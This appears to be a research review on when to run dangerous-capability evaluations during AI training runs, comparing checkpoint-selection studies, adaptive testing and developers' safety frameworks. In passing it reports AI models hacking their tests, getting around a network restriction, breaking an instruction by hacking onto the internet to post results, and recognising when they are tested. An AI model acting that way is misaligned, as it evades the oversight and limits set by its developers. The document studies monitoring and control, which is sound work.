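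A larger study shows that choosing a checkpoint using a measurement that takes little compute can give worse results than keeping the final one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analysed 60 runs in which models learned to solve mathematics problems by imitating example solutions. They selected a checkpoint from each run in three ways and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. They later repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from the final checkpoint, in percentage points.

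| Basis for choosing a checkpoint | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Highest accuracy on validation questions | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints' answers | +0.15 | +0.12 |

Only the two negative results are clearly different from zero. When the researchers increased the validation set from 32 examples to about 300, choosing by accuracy improved by 0.32 points in the mathematics runs, but choosing by loss improved by only 0.05. Measuring loss more precisely barely helped because the main problem was that loss was a poor guide to accuracy, rather than that it was noisy.

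A developer might use a proxy to guess which saved checkpoint is the most capable, then run a full evaluation on that one. In these runs, choosing by loss would on average have picked a checkpoint less capable than the final checkpoint. The difference was under a point, but the typical gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was only 3.5 points in a larger set of runs that included these.

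This narrow range also helps explain why choosing by accuracy gained so little. At 50% accuracy, a score from 300 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, although using the same questions for every checkpoint cancels part of the noise. Verma recommends at least 500 questions for choosing between checkpoints and 1,000 for measuring small differences.

The commonsense results are the stronger evidence, because Chang and colleagues fixed their methods before training and chose the checkpoints before seeing the test results. The mathematics results come from a later analysis of existing runs. Neither experiment tested dangerous capabilities or used reinforcement learning, in which checkpoints may differ more.

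### Uneven schedules in language-model training

Some teams that train language models already space their measurements unevenly, with more of them early in the run. Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 8,800 competition mathematics problems, adding short hints to the prompts. Their system periodically scores the hints again to decide which to include. At step *t* of a run of 2,960 steps, the required wait since the last scoring is

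*Δ(t) = 200 × (1 + ln(1 + 5t/2960))*,

rounded down. By this formula, the system scores the hints at about steps 200, 527, 913, 1,350, 1,831, 2,351 and 2,906. The gaps grow from 200 steps to 555, whereas seven evenly spaced scorings would be about 423 steps apart.

Meng and colleagues do more of the scorings early in training because a better choice of hints then benefits more of the run. That schedule makes sense for hints but not for safety evaluations. If a model's abilities mostly grow, it is more likely to cross a danger threshold late in the run, when the gaps between scorings are longest.

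They also tested a constant interval of 200 steps. The resulting model averaged 71.50% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.93% for the model trained with growing intervals. This difference of 0.43 points is very weak evidence for several reasons:

- Each schedule had only one run, and halving or doubling the 200-step starting interval changed the score by 0.15 to 0.22 points.
- The constant-interval run lasted only about 1,500 steps. The score listed for growing intervals is identical to that of the main run, which could last up to 2,960 steps, so the difference may reflect longer training.
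- The schedules did not use the same number of scorings. Within 1,500 steps, the constant interval gives seven and the growing intervals give four.

Scoring the hints again can average out noise and bring discarded hints back into use, but it can't detect changes in the model being trained, because a frozen copy of the original model produces the scores. Even a reliable advantage for growing intervals would therefore be little evidence about when to evaluate a changing model.

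Developers could learn more from the check the team ran before training. They compared four quick ways of scoring hints with a slower measure of how much each hint improved accuracy. To pass, a quick score needed a rank correlation with the slower measure above 0.6, with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval above 0.4. Only one passed, with a correlation of 0.68. It took about 2 seconds per hint, compared with 200 for the slower measure. A developer could set a similar standard for a proxy before relying on it to schedule evaluations.

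The developer would have to repeat the check during the run, though, because a proxy that ranks hints well at the start may rank them poorly later. Meng and colleagues used the costly measure to find the most useful hints for an untrained model and for a trained one. The two sets overlapped by 0.54 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means no hint in common.

McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) used a simpler uneven schedule in *Manifold Bandits*. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, evaluating them every 10 steps until step 250 and every 50 steps after that. The frequent early evaluations show the first improvements in detail, but the later ones show only coarse trends. If a model crossed a danger threshold after step 250, the crossing could go undetected for up to 50 steps, compared with up to 10 before.

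*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) concentrates measurements at the start even more, with ten checkpoints after the model has produced 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 20 million tokens of training responses. The researchers tested risk preferences and other behaviour at all ten, but left most capability tests until the final checkpoint. For some versions of one model, they also ran some capability tests at every checkpoint, and the scores stayed flat.

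This spacing suits a behaviour that changes by a similar amount with each doubling of training tokens. But seven of the ten checkpoints fall in the first fifth of the 20-million-token range, and the last gap covers half of it. If a crossing is equally likely anywhere in the range, the average detection delay is 15.7% of the range. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would reduce it to 5%.

A developer who adopted one of these schedules for safety evaluations would test least often when the model was most capable. The long gaps late in training are not mistakes, because none of these teams designed its schedule to detect danger.

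### Dividing trials between test cases

Researchers have more evidence that adaptive methods help in choosing what to test than in choosing when to test. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) concerns agents that use tools and talk to simulated users. The evaluator has too many scenarios to run them all after every change to the model, and aims to find as many failures as possible, giving more weight to those with a greater impact.

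The method, Thompson sampling, tracks each scenario's estimated failure rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. Before each trial, it randomly draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, combines it with the impact of a failure, and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios with high estimates get more trials, but uncertain ones also get some. One version also uses scenario features that the evaluator knows beforehand. Thompson sampling's advantage over dividing trials equally is largest when the budget covers a small part of the collection, and shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the collection.

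An invented example shows where this advantage comes from. Suppose an evaluator has 200 scenarios in 20 families of ten, and the agent fails every scenario in two families and none in the others. With 50 trials, a random sample finds 5 of the 20 failures on average. An adaptive evaluator can try one scenario from each family, identify the two bad families after 20 trials, and find the other 18 failures in 18 more trials. With 200 trials, both methods find all 20 failures because they test every scenario.

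This gain may not carry over to the timing of evaluations. The adaptive evaluator in the example can return to a suspicious family at any time, but during training a developer can't test checkpoints that don't exist yet. A failure in one scenario also helps predict how the same model will do in similar scenarios, whereas a low score at one checkpoint doesn't help predict a sudden jump at the next. The gain might carry over better to a search through saved checkpoints after training.

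Adaptive selection can also make scores from different checkpoints hard to compare. In the example, the agent fails 20 of the adaptive evaluator's 38 trials, or 53%, but only 10% of all the scenarios. If the evaluator finds the bad families sooner at the next checkpoint, the observed failure rate rises even if the agent has not changed. A developer who wants both to find failures and to track their rate should keep a fixed random sample of scenarios in every evaluation and use adaptive search for the remaining trials.

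McKenzie and colleagues faced a version of the allocation problem in which the model changes during the search. Their system chooses which of about 17,000 problems to use at each training step, favouring those that the model solves on some attempts but not others, because the model learns most from these. It groups similar problems and uses a result on one to update its estimates for the rest of the group. Its uncertainty about a problem grows when a result is surprising or when the problem has not been tried for a long time.

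Increasing uncertainty over time matches the random-walk model, but increasing it after a surprise departs from the linear-Gaussian theory. That departure is reasonable if a surprise suggests that the AI model has started to change faster, in which case a developer should run the next evaluation sooner.

In these experiments, adaptive selection increased the share of problems that gave a useful training signal by roughly 40% compared with random selection, but no method did best on all the benchmarks. The system spent its first 136 steps trying every problem once before it began to adapt. A developer who can run only ten full evaluations has too few for a comparable period of exploration. There may be enough trials within each evaluation to adapt, however. For example, AISI developed stopping rules because some combinations of model and task need many more runs than others.

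### Testing successive systems

A developer must choose how severe its safety tests should be as well as when to run them, whether it is evaluating successive checkpoints or a series of increasingly capable models. Two simple mathematical models with invented numbers illustrate this choice.

Suppose dangerous abilities come in levels, and each new system has an 80% chance of being one level above the previous one and a 20% chance of being three levels above. The developer knows the previous system's level. If the new system has an ability at a given level and the developer spends a share *s* of its testing effort on that level, it detects the ability with probability *1 − e^(−2s)*. This is 86% for all of the effort and 63% for half of it. The developer estimates the new system's level as the highest level at which it detected an ability.

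| Where the effort goes | Average underestimate (levels) | Chance of underestimating by two levels or more |
|---|---|---|
| All on the next level | 0.54 | 20% |
| Half on the next level, half two levels higher | 0.47 | 7% |
| All two levels higher | 0.88 | 3% |

Splitting the effort gives the lowest average error because testing has diminishing returns. Doubling the effort on the next level raises the chance of detection only from 63% to 86%, while spending the extra effort on more severe tests makes it possible to notice a jump. With these detection rates, the equal split is the best of the three options when the chance of a jump is between about 16% and 58%. If jumps are rarer, concentrating on the next level is best.

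The calculation covers a single system and assumes that the previous estimate was correct. Over several systems, an unnoticed jump would also cause the developer to aim its next tests too low, so the severe tests are more valuable than the average in the table suggests.

Harder tasks generally cost the most to run, so a limited budget can lead evaluators to drop exactly these tests. To see how dropping them delays warning, suppose that each new system has twice the horizon *H* of the previous one, where *H* is the length of task that a system completes half of the time. Suppose also that a system completes a task of length *L* with probability *1/(1 + L/H)*.

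| System's horizon (hours) | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 11% |
| 8 | 50% | 20% |
| 16 | 67% | 33% |
| 32 | 80% | 50% |

A developer who wants a warning when a system can complete 10% of the 32-hour tasks would get it from the first system in the table. If the developer can run only the 8-hour tasks and waits until a system completes 80% of them, the warning comes three systems later. That fourth system already completes half of the 32-hour tasks.

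The developer could instead estimate success on the long tasks from results on shorter ones, but this requires knowing how steeply success falls with length. If the formula were *1/(1 + (L/H)²)*, the first system would complete 20% of the 8-hour tasks but only 1.5% of the 32-hour ones. Running a few long tasks at some evaluations would help the developer tell these possibilities apart. This would be cheaper than running the whole set every time, and safer than leaving out the long tasks until the shorter ones became easy.

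### The studies compared

| Study | Setting | Comparison | Result | Relevance to scheduling full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echevarrieta and colleagues | Small networks, seven control tasks, 30 runs each | Latest network, training return, and separate tests limited by cost | Separate tests chose better networks, especially after large declines | Closest in design, but the rule responded to cost and not to a proxy |
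| Nguyen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, language models up to 1 billion parameters | Reward on the hardest questions against average reward and the last checkpoint | Better in 8 of 12 comparisons with each; differences often small | Suggests a proxy to try, but did not test when to evaluate |
| Chang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 60 mathematics runs and 12 commonsense runs | Choosing by loss, accuracy or agreement against keeping the final checkpoint | Loss did worse by 0.70 and 0.96 points; no clear gain from the others | Good evidence that a proxy can mislead |
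| Meng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one 1.5-billion-parameter model | Growing against constant intervals for scoring hints | 0.43 points in favour of growing intervals, from single runs of apparently unequal length | Very weak; the scores did not track the changing model |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | No comparison of evaluation schedules | Evaluations every 10 steps, then every 50 | An example of sparse late testing |
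| *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* | Ten checkpoints up to 20 million response tokens | No comparison of evaluation schedules | Half of the range lies between the last two checkpoints | An example of even sparser late testing |
| *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* | Tool-using agents, many scenarios | Adaptive against equal allocation of trials | Adaptive allocation found more high-impact failures on small budgets | Useful within an evaluation or for saved checkpoints; weak evidence on timing |

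## When developers and regulators require evaluations

Developers have had to write rules for the timing of evaluations without experiments of this kind to guide them. Their first published rules tied evaluations to growth in computing power. Later versions leave more to the company's judgement, and in 2026 OpenAI added conditions that a training run must meet before it can continue.

### Intervals based on computing power

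Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods, so a method that gets the same result with half the computing power counts as a doubling of effective compute.

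OpenAI chose a shorter interval in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), promising evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that policies typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

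A compute interval is a fixed schedule, because the developer can work out the evaluation points from its training plan. It suits a capability that grows by a similar amount each time compute doubles. But the gaps between evaluations grow during a run and are longest near the end.

Suppose a new training run will use ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, spread evenly over 100 units of time, and the developer will also test the finished model. The new model will have had less compute than the old one until unit 10, so assume that a crossing is equally likely at any time after that.

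| Interval | Evaluation points | Longest gap after unit 10 (units) | Average detection delay (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 40 | 13.9 |
| Fourfold | 40, 100 | 60 | 25.0 |
| Sixfold | 60, 100 | 50 | 22.8 |

Ten evenly spaced evaluations would average a delay of 5 units. The fourfold interval does slightly worse than the sixfold one here only because its one evaluation before the end falls further from the middle of the period. A three-month limit would help little because it would add only one evaluation, midway through a six-month run.

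These intervals are also based on the assumption that danger grows with compute. Reinforcement learning that adds only a tenth to a run's compute will often finish before the next evaluation is due, although a model can start hacking its tests within a few dozen steps. But an outsider could easily check whether a developer followed such a rule if the developer published the effective compute at each evaluation.

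### What replaced the intervals

The second version of Anthropic's policy (October 2024) kept the fourfold rise but allowed six months, instead of three, for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation to accumulate. The third, in effect since February 2026, centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months. The regular interval now applies to these reports rather than to points in a training run, and a report could draw on evaluations of many checkpoints or only one. The third version also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so finding during training that a model has crossed a threshold no longer has as clear a consequence.

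Google DeepMind's second version (February 2025) dropped the earlier numbers and says the company intends to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold, which should give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. This approach is sound in principle. For example, if tests are 10 units apart and capability grows by up to 1 point per unit, the alert threshold must be at least 10 points below the danger threshold. But outsiders would need to know the interval, the assumed growth and the alert threshold to judge whether the margin is large enough.

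The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for evaluations during development and before deployment. It uses automated tests, which can keep pace with frequent releases, and periodic "deeper dives" that check whether those tests are still accurate. It doesn't specify how often to do the deeper dives.

That version sets different rules for its two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, so a test shortly before release could catch it in time, though some security controls must come earlier. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. The Critical rule can work only if OpenAI evaluates the model during training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,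 Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company began rewriting the framework in 2026 as its models approached or crossed these thresholds.

Automation may also have shortened the final tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike a good balance. This is plausible for tests that software can run and grade, but less convincing for tests that need specialists or novice volunteers, since faster computers don't shorten the time those people need.

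### The industry's two-stage practice

The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice in which developers track leading indicators during training that take few resources to measure, and run a fuller assessment when one jumps or falls unexpectedly. A developer may later rely on such an indicator without having measured how many threshold crossings it misses.

A second set of triggers determines how thorough the assessment should be. The developer first compares the new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may conclude that it needs no further biological testing. Otherwise, the developer tests whether the model can supply the dangerous skills that novices lack. If it can, the developer can go on to a simulation. The Forum presents this order as a guide and says developers may run several kinds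 of assessment in parallel or repeat them outside their required schedule.

The first step saves the most effort but is also the most likely to miss something. The Forum accepts that gains on benchmarks do not reliably predict real-world ability, and that two models can do equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, dangerous field. It recommends that specialists look for such cases. The fuller assessments are also slow. If a 100-day run were evaluated every ten days, an assessment that took two weeks would still be unfinished when the next one was due.

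METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. It also begins with low-cost evaluations and uses a threshold of general capability to decide when the developer needs stricter measures. Small developers gain most because they avoid expensive tests for dangers that their models are unlikely to pose. This approach is reasonable as long as dangerous abilities grow along with general ones, but a developer that trains a model specifically for biology or hacking should not rely on it.

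The Forum's account mainly describes its own members' practices. It is good evidence of what developers consider workable, but not of how consistently they follow these practices.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Providers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply.

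The Code calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, over the model's whole life cycle. Signatories must define trigger points for the lighter evaluations in advance and justify them in a written framework. They can base these on time, training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. Among rules with legal backing, this comes closest to requiring a schedule of evaluations during training, but the developer chooses the trigger points and the Code sets no minimum number of evaluations during a run.

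The public may see less of this schedule than the regulator does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of the framework it prepares under the Code. Its section on risk analysis says that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", without giving trigger points. It is more specific about the period before deployment, when OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and checks the results against other evidence, such as tests by specialists. The company treats the result of a single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

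Reports under the Code follow a regular interval, as do those under Anthropic's policy. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. A whole training run could easily take less than six months.

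California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This may reward vague promises, because a violation is easier to show when a company promised ten evaluations and ran nine than when it promised to evaluate "as appropriate".

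### How specific the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. By their standard, a good framework names a measurable sign of risk, sets a threshold for it, and states what safeguards must be in place once a model reaches that threshold. It also leaves a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, and commits the company to pause if it can't provide the safeguards.

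Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything new. Evaluation frequency falls under the monitoring criteria, which are part of a group called risk treatment. The median for that group was 21%, but the group also covers safeguards and security, so its score only indirectly reflects how well the frameworks specify when to evaluate.

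The researchers' comments on wording are more useful here. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. They also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without a clear justification. Dropping the compute intervals could be an example, although a developer could fairly answer that effective compute had become a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does to a model.

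Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and covers companies' written commitments, not their practice. A company with a vague framework may still test its models often. The assessment dates from December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's new rules and the third version of Anthropic's framework.

### OpenAI's new conditions in 2026

OpenAI changed its practice after the July attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that while the company held back its largest planned run, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This order is cautious, though the small runs are only a proxy for the large one.

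OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, the team should pause the activity unless it can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Most triggers lead to an extra test while training continues, but this one stops training if the team remains in doubt, so false alarms delay training instead of using up the evaluation budget. Teams in a hurry may therefore dismiss alarms too quickly, and an outsider would need the record of dismissed alarms to detect this.

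In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries.

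The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use. They recommend tracking how often models recognize tests and setting a rate that blocks further progress. This would help when a model recognizes both the proxy and the full evaluation as tests. They also recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the developer's own sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models. A breakout would reveal both a dangerous ability in the model and a weakness in the containment.

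By November OpenAI had described a process, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During the research stage, OpenAI evaluates how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to another OpenAI post, *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks warnings of misalignment across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. The post gives no warning rate that would lead to a pause.

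Together, these measures look much like triggers with a floor. But the floor leaves a large gap, because all of pre-training and reinforcement learning can happen within the research stage. The September guidelines would fill this gap if they specified how often a developer must renew its documentation during a run.

OpenAI acknowledges some weaknesses in its measurements. Monitors can miss bad behaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in the tasks make models hard to compare. In one study, models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that the tests help compare models even if the exact rates are wrong.

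The company has interrupted its own work to follow its rules. After a model in training got around a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The company also says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But nearly everything known about these measures comes from OpenAI itself, so it isn't independent confirmation.

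### Outside assessors and training-run assessments

Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine the training run itself, including what it rewarded, instead of testing only the finished model. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a first trial of this idea. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may have access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and the researchers responsible for them, depending on their task.

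The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can take samples from relevant checkpoints. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

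METR's task is the most relevant to scheduling. With checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the same run, METR could compare the warnings OpenAI saw at the time with the results of testing each checkpoint thoroughly now. This could reveal bad behaviour that the monitors missed. A single run could be enough to show that a trigger fails, but not to establish that its miss rate is low.

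One objection is that these assessments, like any test of saved checkpoints, come too late to prevent harm during the run, though the findings can still influence the next one. Critics also object to the terms. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the arrangement lets the company easily hide what it wants and falls short of Sam Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The company had recently dismissed all three, so they may have a grievance, but they also know from experience what insiders can see.

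OpenAI can ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms, it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo can therefore tell readers that something is missing, but not what it is. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

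OpenAI had described a broader plan in September. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, several assessments would run in parallel, some for weeks or months, and would cover safety cases both during training and before release. If the pilots lead to this, the complaints about duration will be less justified.

Outside assessors also have a stake in the system, which gives them access, influence and sometimes income. They may hesitate to offend a company that decides whether to invite them back. OpenAI gains credibility from well-regarded assessors even when their task is small. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessors would reduce both problems.

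### Thresholds based on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the thresholds would depend partly on perplexity (a measure of text prediction derived from the loss) and partly on other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

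A developer would know almost immediately when a run passed an agreed level, but the trigger would be hard to apply fairly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are difficult to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.

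Independent testers could deal with the last problem by running every company's models on the same secret text. Perplexity's failure to capture reasoning is more serious. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The other evaluations would have to catch such gains, and the proposal would then need a rule for when to run them. Perplexity could still set a reasonable minimum by requiring a full assessment whenever a pre-training run reaches certain perplexity levels, as the compute intervals once did.

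OpenAI would benefit from a common rule. It cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards, which would place a similar burden on its rivals. OpenAI's interest does not make the argument wrong, since a company that expects to fall behind by testing carefully will probably test less. But the benefit to OpenAI depends on how strict the rule is. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal for international standards, which the company said would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release. Such standards would give developers a common measure without giving anyone the power to stop them.

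### A minimum testing period before internal use

Another proposal is to make developers test a model for a minimum time before their own staff can use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites two incidents from July 2026 as reasons to worry about models that the public has never used. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never on board.

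A set testing period protects careful testers from pressure to finish early. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviours partly because it was so short. Two weeks would give a developer time to run, once and in parallel, most of the assessments that the Forum describes.

A two-week testing period would take up almost a quarter of the time for a company that begins using a new model every 60 days. The company would lose the model's help with its own research during those weeks, and that loss grows as models do more of the work. A common rule would delay competitors too, but companies with large testing teams would make better use of the time than those with small teams. Outsiders such as Hugging Face would benefit most, since they bear part of the risk and gain little when companies start using new models sooner.

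A developer could also comply by waiting without running any tests, so the rule would need to specify which tests the developer must complete and set the waiting period only as a minimum. More basically, the period starts too late to prevent what models do during training and evaluations, including the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would therefore still need containment and monitoring during training.

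### Testing more often as capability grows

The last proposal is to evaluate more often as a model approaches a danger threshold. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this, and the theory of detection supports it. But if a model stays just below the threshold, the frequent evaluations could use up the whole evaluation budget.

A developer can avoid that by treating a score just below the threshold as if it had crossed it. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 45% in an evaluation of 158 trials, the 95% interval extends to about 53%, so the developer can't rule out a crossing. Testing again next week would probably leave the same uncertainty. The developer could apply the safeguards for the higher level at once and save the remaining evaluations for the next threshold. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, applying stricter monitoring in August when it had determined only that the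 model might have critical cyber capabilities.

This takes the developer's money and time even when the model is safe, so the developer has a reason to set the threshold high or choose an easier test. The approach works best if the developer sets the threshold, test and margin before the run begins, and publishes them.

### Which rules are fixed, triggered or mixed

| Rule or proposal | Type | What sets the timing | Can outsiders check it? |
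|---|---|---|---|
| Compute intervals of 2023 and 2024 | Fixed | Growth in effective compute, or elapsed time | Yes, if the developer publishes the compute at each evaluation |
| Anthropic's policy of 2026 | Fixed, for reports | Three to six months | The dates of reports, but not the timing of evaluations within a run |
| Google DeepMind's second framework | Mixed | Regular tests, with more if progress speeds up | No, without the interval and the alert threshold |
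| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Fixed before deployment, unspecified during training | Release | Partly, from the results published at release |
| EU Code of Practice | Mixed | A full assessment before sale, and trigger points that the developer chooses | By the regulator; by the public only if the developer publishes its trigger points |
| Frontier Model Forum's two-stage practice | Triggered | Unexpected changes in cheap indicators | No |
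| OpenAI's conditions of 2026 | Mixed | Changes of stage, and alerts from monitors | Only where outside assessors have access |
| Perplexity thresholds | Triggered | An agreed level of perplexity | Not yet, because the values come from internal code |
| Minimum testing period | Fixed | The start of internal use | Yes, if the developer publishes the dates and the tests |
| More frequent tests near a threshold | Triggered | The latest result | Yes, if the developer publishes the rule and the results |

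Testing at release is the easiest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and similar policies commit developers to publishing results with each frontier model. Under the company rules now in force, developers don't have to publish enough for outsiders to check when evaluations are run during training. To make that possible, a developer would have to publish a short log of each training run, listing the date and training step of every full evaluation, the reason for running it, and every alarm that did not lead to a full evaluation. The log need not reveal how the model works, and it would give developers the data on missed threshold crossings and false alarms that they need to judge their triggers.
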